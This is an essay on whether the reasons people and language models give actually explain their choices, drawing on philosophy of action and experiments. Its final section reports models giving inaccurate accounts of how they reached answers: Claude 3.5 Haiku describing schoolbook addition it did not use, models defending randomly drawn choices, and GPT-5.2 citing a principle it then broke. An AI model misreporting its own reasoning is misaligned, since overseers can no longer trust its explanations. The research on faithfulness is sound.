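Davidson adds that we can know what caused an event without first observing a repeated pattern. A person who sees a rock hit a window knows that the rock broke it, even if she has never seen a window break before. But she sees the rock hit the glass, whereas the recruiter doesn't see her belief produce her choice, and Davidson doesn't explain how the recruiter could know that it did.

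The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré raised a different objection, that ordinary causal claims imply generalisations and claims about reasons don't. If a man hands over money because a robber threatened him, it doesn't follow that he would do so again in the same circumstances. Davidson replied that a causal claim implies only that some law covers the case, perhaps in terms quite different from those of the claim. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. It is then true that the event on page 5 caused the event on page 13, but nobody would look for a law about newspaper pages, and looking for one about hurricanes and catastrophes is only slightly more promising.

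Davidson accepts much of the idea that reasons explain actions by fitting them into patterns. He agrees that a reason gives an action a new description and a place in a larger picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* notes that he reuses several Wittgensteinian ideas while rejecting the conclusion that reasons can't be causes. But he denies that fitting a pattern is enough to explain an action. Melden's driver may be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal and know how, yet raise his arm to wave at a friend, in which case his reason to signal isn't why he raised his arm.

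Tanney's side can reply by adding context. Perhaps the recruiter would have chosen the applicant even if he couldn't start for months, but not if he had less experience. Those facts would favour experience as her reason. A causalist will say they do so because they are evidence of what caused her choice. But one thing can depend on another without being its effect. In Jaegwon Kim's example, Xanthippe would not have become a widow if Socrates had not died, but his death didn't cause her widowhood in the way the hemlock caused his death.

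Opponents of the causal view still have to say what kind of dependence connects a reason with an action, if it isn't causal. Fritts reports in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations* that critics have long faulted non-causal accounts for attacking causalism without offering a positive theory. Such a theory has to connect a person's reasons with what she actually does, not only with what she ought to do.

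### Reasons that cause actions in the wrong way

Causalists also face a problem, because a reason can cause the action it favours without being the reason for it. Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They cause him to let go, and they would make letting go reasonable from his point of view, but he never chooses to do it and does not do it intentionally.

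Philosophers call such a route from reason to action a *deviant causal chain*. Some deviant chains involve events outside the agent. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the events must roughly follow the agent's plan. The man planned to kill his victim with the bullet, so his case fails Armstrong's test.

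That repair doesn't help with the climber, because the causal chain goes wrong between his thoughts and the movement of his hand. Adding that the belief and the want must first produce a further want to let go doesn't help either, since this new want might also unnerve him. Davidson would need to say that the attitudes caused the action through practical reasoning, and then explain how reasoning causes actions when nothing goes wrong. He writes that he despairs of spelling this out.

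The same thing could happen to the recruiter. While she is still undecided, the thought of working with someone so experienced might excite her so much that her hand slips and she clicks "offer the job". She would not have clicked without believing the applicant was experienced, so a test that removed the belief would correctly show that it made a difference. But it would be wrong to conclude that she chose him because of his experience, since she hadn't chosen anyone.

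Davidson's failure to define the right sort of causation doesn't refute the claim that reasons must be causes. The climber's case shows that causation isn't sufficient, whereas the argument about two good reasons was meant to show that it is necessary. But the failure does weaken Davidson's complaint that his opponents leave the word "because" unexplained, since he has explained only part of it himself and hasn't said what separates acting for a reason from being upset by one.

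### If physical events are enough

A more general worry is that reasons never cause actions, because physical events in the brain are enough to cause them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of Jennie, who eats a peach because she wants one. Her arm also moves because her muscles contract, and they contract because motor neurons release chemicals where nerve meets muscle, and so on. If those physical events were enough to move her arm, her wanting the peach seems to have played no part in causing the movement.

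Philosophers call this the *exclusion problem*. It relies on the principle that an event can't have two distinct sufficient causes unless it is overdetermined. The recruiter's liking and her comparison might sometimes overdetermine her choice, but it is much harder to believe that every human action has one sufficient cause in the brain and another in the mind.

Davidson's answer is that there is only one cause. He calls his position *anomalous monism*, and he set it out in *Mental Events* (1970) by reconciling three principles that appear to conflict:

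- Mental events sometimes cause physical events.
- When one event causes another, some description of the two falls under a strict law.
- There are no strict laws about events described in mental terms.

Suppose that the recruiter's decision caused her finger to move. The second principle implies that a strict law covers the two events, and the third implies that this law can't be stated in words such as "decision" or "belief". It must therefore be a physical law, and it can apply to her decision only if her decision also has a physical description. So her decision is a physical event. The decision and the event in her brain are the same event, just as Davidson's flipping the switch and his alerting the prowler are the same action, so they aren't rival causes of the movement.

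This doesn't imply that everyone who makes the same decision is in the same kind of brain state, because Davidson identifies individual mental events with individual physical events, not mental kinds with physical kinds. He also admits that his proof is conditional, because he assumes the first two principles without arguing for them and his case for the third may not persuade everyone.

Many critics accept that the decision is a physical event and ask which of its features caused the action. Fred Dretske imagined a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered whatever they meant. If only physical laws connect the recruiter's decision with her movement, the fact that it was a decision about experience might be as irrelevant to the movement as the meaning of the soprano's words is to the shattering. The Stanford Encyclopedia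 of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes the problem as how anything mental could be a cause "qua mental", that is, because of its mental features.

One response is to extend the identity from events to their features. Robb (2013) argues in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem* that every mental property is a physical property, so physical properties can't exclude it. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accept instead that the detailed physical properties produce the effect, and ask why less detailed explanations are still worth giving.

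In one of Jackson and Pettit's examples, water boils in a closed glass flask and the flask cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass hard enough to break a bond, but we also say that the flask cracked because the water was so hot. They call the explanation that cites the heat a *program explanation*, because the heat ensured that some molecule would strike hard enough, much as a computer program ensures that the machine will carry out suitable operations.

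An explanation that names the molecule is more detailed, but it leaves out that the flask would have cracked anyway if that molecule had gone elsewhere. Similarly, slightly different patterns of activity in the recruiter's brain could have amounted to a belief that the applicant had more experience, and she might still have chosen him with any of them. If so, "more relevant experience" conveys something that a record of her neurons would not reveal by itself.

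Kim objects that program explanations give information about causes without citing one. On his reading, we can infer from the heat that some molecule was bound to crack the glass, but the heat adds nothing to the molecule's impact. Something can also guarantee an effect without being relevant to it. Hot water on a Tuesday guarantees that the flask will crack, but the day is irrelevant.

Kim's exclusion problem matters if a cause has to make a separate contribution to the action. It matters less for judging whether a stated reason is true, because the same argument threatens almost any psychological explanation. If neurons leave no causal role for the recruiter's belief about experience, they also leave none for her liking of the familiar employer. Someone who suspects that she acted on that liking instead of her stated reason needs evidence about this particular choice, which the exclusion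 problem doesn't provide.

### What causalism requires of a stated reason

For a causalist, "more relevant experience" is a true explanation if the recruiter's belief that the applicant had more relevant experience, together with her preference for experienced staff, caused her choice in the normal way. Other causes can have contributed. Davidson remarks that what people later call *the* reason was often one of many considerations at the time.

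The cited reason must normally have made a difference to the choice, except when the choice is overdetermined. Davidson allows for this exception in *Freedom to Act* (1973), where he says that a man may act on his own wants and beliefs even if something else would otherwise have caused him to do the same thing.

The recruiter doesn't have to describe the mechanism either. A person can correctly say that a rock broke the window without knowing how glass fractures. If the recruiter adds that she scored both files and compared the totals, that is a further claim about how she chose, and it could be false even if her stated reason is true.

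Whether the stated reason is true is less obvious when the recruiter is biased. Suppose that being listed first made the applicant's experience look better than it was, and that the recruiter chose him for that experience. On Davidson's account her stated reason is true, because her belief that his experience gave him an advantage caused her choice, even though the belief was false. She would still be wrong to add that the order of the files had not affected her. If being listed first instead made her favour him directly, and his experience looked better only because she already favoured him, her belief did not cause her choice and her stated reason is false.

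Swapping the files would reverse her choice in both cases, so the swap alone can't show which one occurred. To find out, her colleague would have to change her belief about the first applicant's experience while keeping the order the same. Before she decides, he could tell her that one of the jobs listed in the first file belongs to someone else, and see whether she still picks the applicant at the top of the list.

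## The view that giving a reason justifies and commits

Suppose the colleague's test shows that the applicant's experience did not lead the recruiter to choose him. A causalist would conclude that her stated reason was false. Several philosophers and psychologists think this conclusion overlooks much of what she was doing when she gave the reason. They think people who give reasons are mainly defending their choices and showing others what to expect of them, rather than reporting what went on in their minds.

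In Anscombe's *Intention*, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. Psychologists who test whether people's reasons are accurate treat those reasons like the detective's record. If the recruiter's reason is more like the shopping list, and a later choice doesn't fit it, the fault is in the choice.

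### Answering "why?" by looking at the files

Anscombe thought that people who are asked "Why?" as a request for their reasons can refuse the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that." Someone who answers "for no particular reason" accepts the question but has no reason to give. If the colleague asks the recruiter why she favoured the name at the top of the list, she can honestly say she didn't know she was favouring it. The order may have caused her choice, but it wasn't her reason for it.

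The philosopher Richard Moran applied a similar idea to belief. In an example from Gareth Evans, someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war. You answer by thinking about armies and alliances, just as you would if the question were whether there will be a war, rather than by searching your mind for a belief. Moran calls this *transparency*, meaning that a person can answer a question about what she believes by answering the corresponding question about the world. If someone then asks why she believes it, she gives her evidence, and in doing so she endorses it as good evidence.

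Transparency works for questions about what a person thinks now. If the colleague asks, "Why do you think he's the better applicant?", the recruiter can answer by reading the files. If the colleague asks why she chose that applicant yesterday, the files show what she could have said in his favour, but not what led her to choose him.

People may confuse being asked how they made a choice with being asked to justify it. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines a shopper in the stocking study, Swati, who takes "Why did you choose this pair?" as a request for a justification and says that her pair is the brightest. Swati hasn't misreported how she chose, because she wasn't trying to report it. But the stockings were identical, so her answer doesn't justify her choice either.

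Transparency can also mislead people about their present attitudes. The recruiter might look at the evidence, sincerely conclude that age has no bearing on the job, and go on rejecting older applicants.

### Making a reason true

Victoria McGeer's *regulative view* addresses this gap between what people conclude and what they do. McGeer argues that people have special authority about their own minds because they can shape their minds, not because they observe them especially accurately. She calls this "maker's knowledge". In *Mind-making practices*, she describes everyday talk about beliefs and desires as a way for people to form and regulate their minds according to shared norms, as well as to find out what is already there.

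For example, the recruiter says she chose based on experience. A month later she is drawn to an applicant who has little experience but worked at her old firm. She may remember what she said and reconsider. If she doesn't, her colleague can ask why she is no longer choosing based on experience. If she keeps correcting herself, experience will come to decide her choices, and "I choose based on experience" will be true of her partly because she said it. The philosopher Uwe Peters uses this view to argue that explanations of AI systems lack something that human reasons have.

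On this account, a person who confabulates may still have some authority over what she later thinks and does. In *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?*, De Bruin and Strijbos (2019) distinguish the threat to authority from the threat to self-knowledge, and emphasise what they call "self-know-how". A recruiter with little insight into why she made yesterday's choice might still be good at holding herself to a standard.

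However, keeping to the standard can't change what caused the original choice, just as a shopping list written after leaving the shop can't have guided what was bought there, though it may be a good guide to the next trip.

### Do later choices follow the reason?

If the regulative view is right, people should choose differently after giving a reason, and the change should fit the reason they gave. They should also change more than people who made the same choice without explaining it.

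Researchers have long reported that people like things more after choosing them, but part of this effect may be a statistical illusion. In the usual experiment, people rate some paintings, choose between two they rated about equally, and rate them all again. The chosen painting's rating tends to rise. Chen and Risen found the same rise when people chose only after both ratings, so choosing could not have caused it. A choice shows which painting someone already slightly preferred, and an imprecise second rating is likely to favor the same one.

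Choice blindness experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which choices to reverse. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues gave 40 people the same task with faces, swapped three choices for each person, and then had everyone choose from all the pairs again. People picked their original face again in 93% of the normal trials but only 57% of the swapped ones. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they picked it only 44% of the time, so they chose the face they had first rejected more than half the time.

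These results show that a choice someone never made can alter her later choices, but they don't show that the reasons she gave caused the change. Everyone explained the choices in question, so believing that they had chosen a face might have been enough to change their later choices. The second round also used the same pairs, so someone who had praised a face for its big eyes might have picked it again without caring any more about big eyes in general. To test the regulative view, researchers would need to offer her new faces and compare her with people who had given no reasons.

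People also don't always adopt the choice they are given. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) studied investment and pension choices in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*. Of the responses from people who had missed a swap, 20% implied a significant change of preference and 62% stuck to the original preference.

### Reasons for other people

In their *argumentative theory of reasoning*, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. The theory explains why people look for arguments on their own side and settle for weak ones. In a discussion, it often makes sense to start with a quick argument and improve it only if someone objects. Listeners should be more careful, because a bad argument could mislead them.

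Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether people are more critical of an argument when they think it is someone else's. They asked 237 people to answer five logic puzzles and explain each answer. They then showed everyone the puzzles again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and let people change their minds. For one puzzle, the argument was really the person's own, and a different answer was shown on the screen as the one they had given.

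When the researchers described the trick afterwards, 53% of people said they had noticed it. Among the others, 56% had rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers, compared with 41% of their arguments for right ones.

In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer before trying to justify it. Justifying their answers did little to expose mistakes. On one puzzle, people changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones. The researchers later presented people's own arguments about that puzzle as someone else's. Those who didn't notice rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

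The trick changed both who seemed to have written the argument and which answer people thought was theirs. They may have rejected the argument because it contradicted "their" answer, not because a stranger seemed to have written it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report other research in which people judged equally strong arguments much the same whether they trusted or distrusted the source, which suggests that disagreement matters more than authorship. Either way, people were better at telling their good arguments from their bad ones when they were no longer defending them.

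A colleague who prefers the second applicant may therefore judge the recruiter's reason better than she can. But the experiments tested how well people judge arguments, not whether they can tell what led someone to an answer.

### Learning from one's own behaviour

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalization can be useful. By rationalization he means inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made a past action rational, and often then adopting them. Instincts, habits and social norms can lead people to act sensibly without reasoning. He suggests that rationalization turns what is sensible about such actions into beliefs and desires that people can use when they do reason.

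One of Cushman's examples is a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of the forbidden species are toxic, but many women obey the taboo simply because it is the custom. A woman might explain her behaviour by saying that these fish are dangerous. If she had no such belief when she avoided them, her explanation is false. But the belief itself is mostly true, and she can now use it to work out that she shouldn't feed the fish to a sick relative. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction".

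He compares the process to Bayesian inference, in which

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief).

The probability of a belief given an action is proportional to how likely the belief would make the action, multiplied by how plausible the belief already was. Someone who instinctively recoils from a snake could explain her reaction by supposing that snakes bite or that they fire crossbows. Either belief would make recoiling sensible, but only the first is plausible, so she should adopt that one.

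Cushman's argument depends on what produced the action. If someone wants cookies, knows they are in the kitchen and absent-mindedly walks into the living room, she shouldn't conclude that she never wanted them. Cushman accepts that rationalization would spread errors if all actions came from either sound reasoning or mistakes. He claims that it is useful on average because actions also come from instincts, habits and norms, which are usually adaptive.

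In one of the replies published alongside Cushman's article, Jason D'Cruz points out that whether rationalization is beneficial on average is an empirical question, and that it can make people's beliefs about the world less accurate. He imagines a scientist who ignores sound criticism by telling herself that her colleagues can't understand her original ideas. If she believes this, she may persist until she loses her career.

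Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer doubt that rationalization is common, and Stafford also disputes the evidence for it in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*. In one experiment Cushman cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one of two holiday destinations. Dahl and Waltzer note that the trick raised people's ratings of that destination by an average of only 0.08 points on a six-point scale, and that the experiment didn't show that anyone had invented a reason.

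Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach object to Cushman's treatment of habits. Someone who habitually turns on the light when she enters a room already wants to see and knows what the switch does, so she doesn't need to invent a belief or desire. Cushman answers this kind of worry by saying that people can forget, or never notice, what made a habit useful. That seems right for some habits, but it leaves fewer cases in which rationalizing a habit would teach anything new.

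Other critics question what makes the fiction useful. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalization sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs *less* accurate, so a benefit to the decision-maker doesn't prove that her new belief is true. Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (*The rationale of rationalization*, 2020) broadly accept the phrase "useful fiction" but find Cushman unclear about whether beliefs and desires are themselves real.

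Sacha Altay and Mercier offer a rival explanation, that people rationalize to protect their reputations. They cite evidence that people feel less need to rationalize what they do in private, and that the effect of having to justify a choice depends on the audience. In one study, having to justify their choice made people in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to.

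Altay and Mercier also explain why people stick to their rationalizations. Someone who gives a reason implies that she shares her listeners' values, acted on them, and will keep doing so. If she felt free to ignore the reason next time, her listeners would have little use for it and would stop trusting her. Like McGeer, Altay and Mercier expect people to act later in line with the reasons they have given, but they emphasise the social penalty for breaking a commitment. Cushman accepts that managing reputation is probably part of what rationalization is for, and most of the evidence on either side is compatible with rationalization serving both that purpose and the one Cushman proposes.

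### What confabulation can be good for

Bortolotti defends confabulation more cautiously. She accepts that a confabulated explanation is ungrounded and adds that it may lead a person to adopt further unfounded beliefs. A shopper might say she chose a nightgown for its softness when its position influenced her choice. If it really is the softest, her belief about the nightgown is still true. But if she says the same about identical stockings, she acquires a false belief about the stockings as well as about why she chose them.

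Yet Bortolotti thinks confabulation can also help people gain knowledge. Giving a reason lets others question it, which may bring up considerations the speaker had missed. Giving a reason also helps the speaker see herself as a competent person with fairly stable values, and people who see themselves that way tend to persist with their goals and solve problems better. In a study Bortolotti cites, job-seeking graduates who played down how much their preferences had changed felt better about their prospects and were more likely to get desirable offers.

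She says that these benefits don't cancel the costs. Some of the benefits don't require confabulation. Her discussion suggests that "I don't know why I chose it" could start an equally good conversation if listeners took it to mean there was an answer to find. But saying this would do less for the speaker's sense of competence, and the true explanation, "it was on the right", might do no better.

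### A biased director who keeps her word

Bortolotti also describes a company director who hires Tim over Arya and says that Tim was more confident and had more relevant experience. In fact, Arya performed just as well and had just as much experience. The director chose Tim because of biases she doesn't know she has. Suppose she sincerely believes her explanation and from then on keeps to experience as her standard.

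On the regulative view, the director's commitment may do good. If a later applicant like Arya has more experience than one like Tim, the director will hire her, perhaps despite initially preferring the other applicant. Experience will then be an operative reason in that choice, though it wasn't in the first.

But she can keep to her reason and still be biased. Suppose she makes 100 more appointments, each time choosing between an applicant like Tim and one like Arya.

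| Who has more experience | Pairs | Applicants like Tim hired | Applicants like Arya hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant like Tim | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| The applicant like Arya | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Neither | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 30 |

She never hires the less experienced applicant, so anyone who checks only whether she breaks her rule will find nothing wrong. Yet because her bias decides every tie, she hires 70 applicants like Tim and 30 like Arya, although the two groups are equally experienced.

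A colleague who looks at the files will see that experience can't justify her choice in the 40 ties, which is the kind of check Mercier and Sperber would hope for. He will have more trouble spotting the bias if it affects which experience she considers relevant, especially if he shares that bias. Her reason may then satisfy everyone she has to answer to, which on Altay and Mercier's account is much of what a reason is for.

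Cushman's argument helps her even less. If she learned her bias from the people around her, she could rationalize it by concluding that applicants like Tim are more capable. That would turn a habit of favouring them into an explicit false belief. Some norms may benefit the people who follow them without containing any truth about the people they disadvantage. Confabulating may also protect her self-image. Bortolotti notes that such a director might learn about implicit bias at a training workshop and still deny that it applies to her.

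None of these views makes it true that she hired Tim *because* of his experience. She may have justified some later choices and changed how she makes them, but Arya would still be right that the explanation for her own rejection was false.

The director's commitment gives Arya grounds for a complaint that doesn't depend on a theory of what went on in the director's mind. If experience is the standard and Arya had as much as Tim, the director's reason doesn't support rejecting her. The director would have to either reconsider the appointment or name another difference between Arya and Tim and be willing to apply that standard to the next hundred pairs as well.

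## Do models explain finished choices as people do?

The company's model named the first applicant and then gave "more relevant experience" as its reason. Much like the recruiter when her colleague asked why, it was explaining a choice it had already made. Researchers have begun to test such explanations with experimental designs borrowed from psychology. They can also do things that are impossible with a person, such as deleting every trace of the model's answer or rerunning the choice from an identical starting point.

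### Reporting preferences that nobody could guess

*Self-Interpretability*, by Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and two colleagues, is the closest copy of Morris and colleagues' study of people choosing homes and movies. The researchers *fine-tuned* two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which means they trained the finished models further on new examples, to give them preferences that common sense could not predict. Each example included an instruction to imagine being a character, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, two options described by five attributes, and the character's choice.

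The researchers used 100 characters, each with a different kind of thing to choose between and 50 choices to make. They drew every character's five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Each character always chose the option with the higher weighted total, but the examples didn't include the weights.

The fine-tuned models then made 5,000 new choices each, and the researchers fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the random weights, so both models had learned the preferences fairly well. In separate conversations that included no earlier choices, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated 0.54 with the fitted ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models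 answered the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

The researchers next trained the models to report the weights by showing them the right ones for half the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Common sense may account for more of the accuracy here, because the models were choosing, for example, a cereal for Jean Valjean based on what such a person would probably like.

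### Why these scores can't be ranked against people's

Plunkett and colleagues describe the trained models' scores as similar to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, whose averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 depending on the study. But the two teams calculated their scores differently. Morris and colleagues worked out a correlation for each person and averaged the results, whereas Plunkett and colleagues pooled 500 weights from 100 characters into one correlation. These methods can give different answers from the same data, so the scores don't reliably show that untrained models fall just below people choosing movies, or that trained ones fall just below people choosing homes.

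A correlation also depends on how widely the true weights vary, which the experimenters set for the models but not for people. Suppose a model's reports gave only the direction of each preference, with 100 for every attribute Macbeth wanted more of and −100 for every attribute he wanted less of. If the true weights were spread evenly between −100 and 100, their average size would be 50 and their standard deviation about 57.7, so the correlation between the reports and the true weights would be 50 / 57.7, or about 0.87. A score of 0.74 therefore doesn't show that a model's reports reflected how much each attribute mattered.

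The tasks differed too. People described choices they had just made for themselves, based on preferences they already had. The models described how they would choose on behalf of a character, without having made any choices in that conversation. Their reports were more like a recruiter's account of what she generally looks for than her reason for picking a particular applicant.

The most important difference is that no observer in the model experiment saw the choices. Morris and colleagues based their case for privileged access on a comparison with such observers. The untuned models had seen none of Macbeth's choices, much like the outsiders in the job-application study. A second model that read 50 of those choices might have guessed Macbeth's weights more accurately than the fine-tuned model reported them.

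Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the models introspect. They acknowledge that fine-tuning a model to choose condos with low ceilings may also have made it more likely to say that low ceilings matter, without any introspection. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and later work on open models has examined this question further.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

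In the same single-author preprint (an article posted without waiting for peer review), Wu followed the human choice blindness experiment with a version for fifteen language models. The models included DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer models have since replaced most of the fifteen. Each model compared two AI answers, picked the better one and justified its choice. Wu then calmly replied as if the model had picked the other answer ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that answer stronger.

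Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first called one answer unhelpful and repetitive. When the model was told that it had preferred this answer, it wrote that the answer was focused, clear and relevant.

Most of the models seem much better at noticing swaps than the people in Wu's experiment, who failed to report 91% of them. But each model's context still included its first reply, with the letter of the answer it had chosen and its reasons. The people saw one unlabelled answer and had no notes. With a written record of their choice and reasons, far fewer of them would probably have missed the swap.

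Wu also ran a version in which the first reply contained only the letter, with no justification. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Wu had removed its chain of thought in both versions, so the difference came from the justification. Three other models also accepted the false statement significantly more often, one accepted it less often, and six rejected it almost every time in both versions. Wu concludes that some models catch the mistake by comparing the user's statement with their own earlier text, rather than by monitoring themselves.

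The result is ambiguous because the letter was still available to DeepSeek-R1. The model could have objected, but it may have treated the user's remark as a request to argue for the other answer. Another of Wu's conditions makes this explanation more plausible. When the user correctly named the model's choice but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. Many of these models had reliably corrected the user's calmly stated mistake, so they had not lost track of what they chose. Like people's silence, an acceptance rate doesn't distinguish failing to detect a swap from going along with it.

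### Having a record is different from remembering

A person relies on memory to recall choosing an answer, and that memory may have faded or changed. A model's earlier reply is part of its input, along with everything the user has typed, so the reply is more like the recruiter's written notes than her memory. Notes are exact, but other people can read them too, so an explanation based on them needs no privileged access. Other people can also alter the notes or throw them away.

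In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that they describe as impossible with people. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model since succeeded by a newer generation, which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". In some versions, the prompt also included advice supposedly from another model.

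Averaged over the different kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The model never changed a visible answer when it received no advice or advice that agreed. Some of the changes in the hidden condition came from randomness in how the model picks words, so not every change there reflects a reason to answer differently. But making the first answer visible clearly made the model more likely to repeat it.

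The researchers compare this with people's tendency to favour options they have already chosen. An answer can therefore influence its own explanation once it appears in the text. If the hiring model's first reply names an applicant, its next reply depends partly on that name, as well as on whatever in the files led to it. We can't tell how much each influenced the explanation just by reading it.

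### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that it used parallel routes. One estimated the sum, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together, these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

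The explanation is a good justification, because the schoolbook method does give 95, and it's what most people would say. But it misdescribes how the model got the answer. It presents a single sequence of steps, while the researchers found several processes running at once. The model learned to add by getting better at predicting text and learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, and nothing in that training required its descriptions to match its method.

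An adult could make a similar mistake in Ericsson and Simon's example of adding 3 and 4. If a child asks how she got the answer, the adult may recite a method she no longer uses. The Anthropic case is unusual because the researchers could compare the model's explanation with a trace of its calculation. The trace came from a simplified replica of the model, so it may be incomplete, and the model is now out of date. One sum is also weak evidence of how often models misdescribe what they do.

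### Explaining the result of a random draw

Models usually pick each word partly at random. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, used this randomness to test whether a model that reports an earlier choice had actually made one. Shkolnikov showed two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told each model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE".

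Every run then had exactly the same text. Given the same text and the same fixed internal values, a model computes the same thing, so one run could not have contained a secret 3 while another contained a secret 7. When Shkolnikov later asked the models which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. When the text instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to 8, so they could keep a secret choice when there was one.

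Shkolnikov also let a random draw settle the choice and added the result to the conversation. The models' later reports matched that result in about 99% of cases, and their explanations defended it. In a control condition, the text included both a choice and a reason for it before the request for an explanation, and the models gave that reason. So an explanation can fit a choice without reporting anything that led to it.

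Suppose the hiring model gives the first applicant a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. In 100 runs it will name the first about 60 times and the second about 40, and each time it may give "more relevant experience" as the reason. The files and the model's calculations are identical until a name is randomly drawn, so no fact about experience explains why run 12 ended differently from run 13. Experience might still explain why the first applicant's probability was 0.6 and not 0.4. If so, a fully accurate explanation would be that experience made the first applicant somewhat more likely to be named, and the random draw settled the choice.

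The formula that Morris and colleagues fitted to people's choices also gives only a probability for each option. But nobody can return a person to the state she was in before she chose, so we can't tell whether she would have chosen differently or whether the formula left something out.

Picking a secret number is an extreme case, because there is no reason to prefer one number over another. If one applicant is far better qualified than the others, a model may give him a probability close to 1 before it samples an answer, and an explanation could then describe why the model favoured him. Shkolnikov accepts that models can have such strong preferences, but objects to treating a later report as proof of them.

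### Explanations that help predict other choices

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a test of whether a model's explanations help predict its answers. Eighteen models were asked questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained each answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient who differed in one or two details, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it.

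If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

This score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation produced. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has added 6 of the 20 missing points, so the score is 30%. Scores ranged from 11% to about 37% across the eighteen models, which included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 that now have successors.

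Mayne and colleagues then ran a form of observer test, replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question.

| Models explained | Score with their own explanations | Score with outsiders' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
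| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations consistently helped the predictor more than outsiders' explanations did, even when the outsider was a stronger model. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But the outsiders' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the same benefit, so most of what the predictor learned could also come from another model's plausible explanation of the answer.

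The small remaining advantage might also come from the model's similarity to itself rather than from access to its own workings. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) cites an earlier study of judgments about language, in which a model's apparent advantage at reporting on itself largely disappeared after the researchers accounted for similarity between models. An outsider from the same family might have explained the answers nearly as well as the model itself. Mayne and colleagues also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so not all of their results concern finished choices.

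In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although an observer who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

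This looks like the case of the director who hired Tim and gave a respectable reason, but concealed social bias doesn't seem to explain most of the misleading cases. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing race or sex did not. The models seemed to have trouble describing how they used details relevant to the task.

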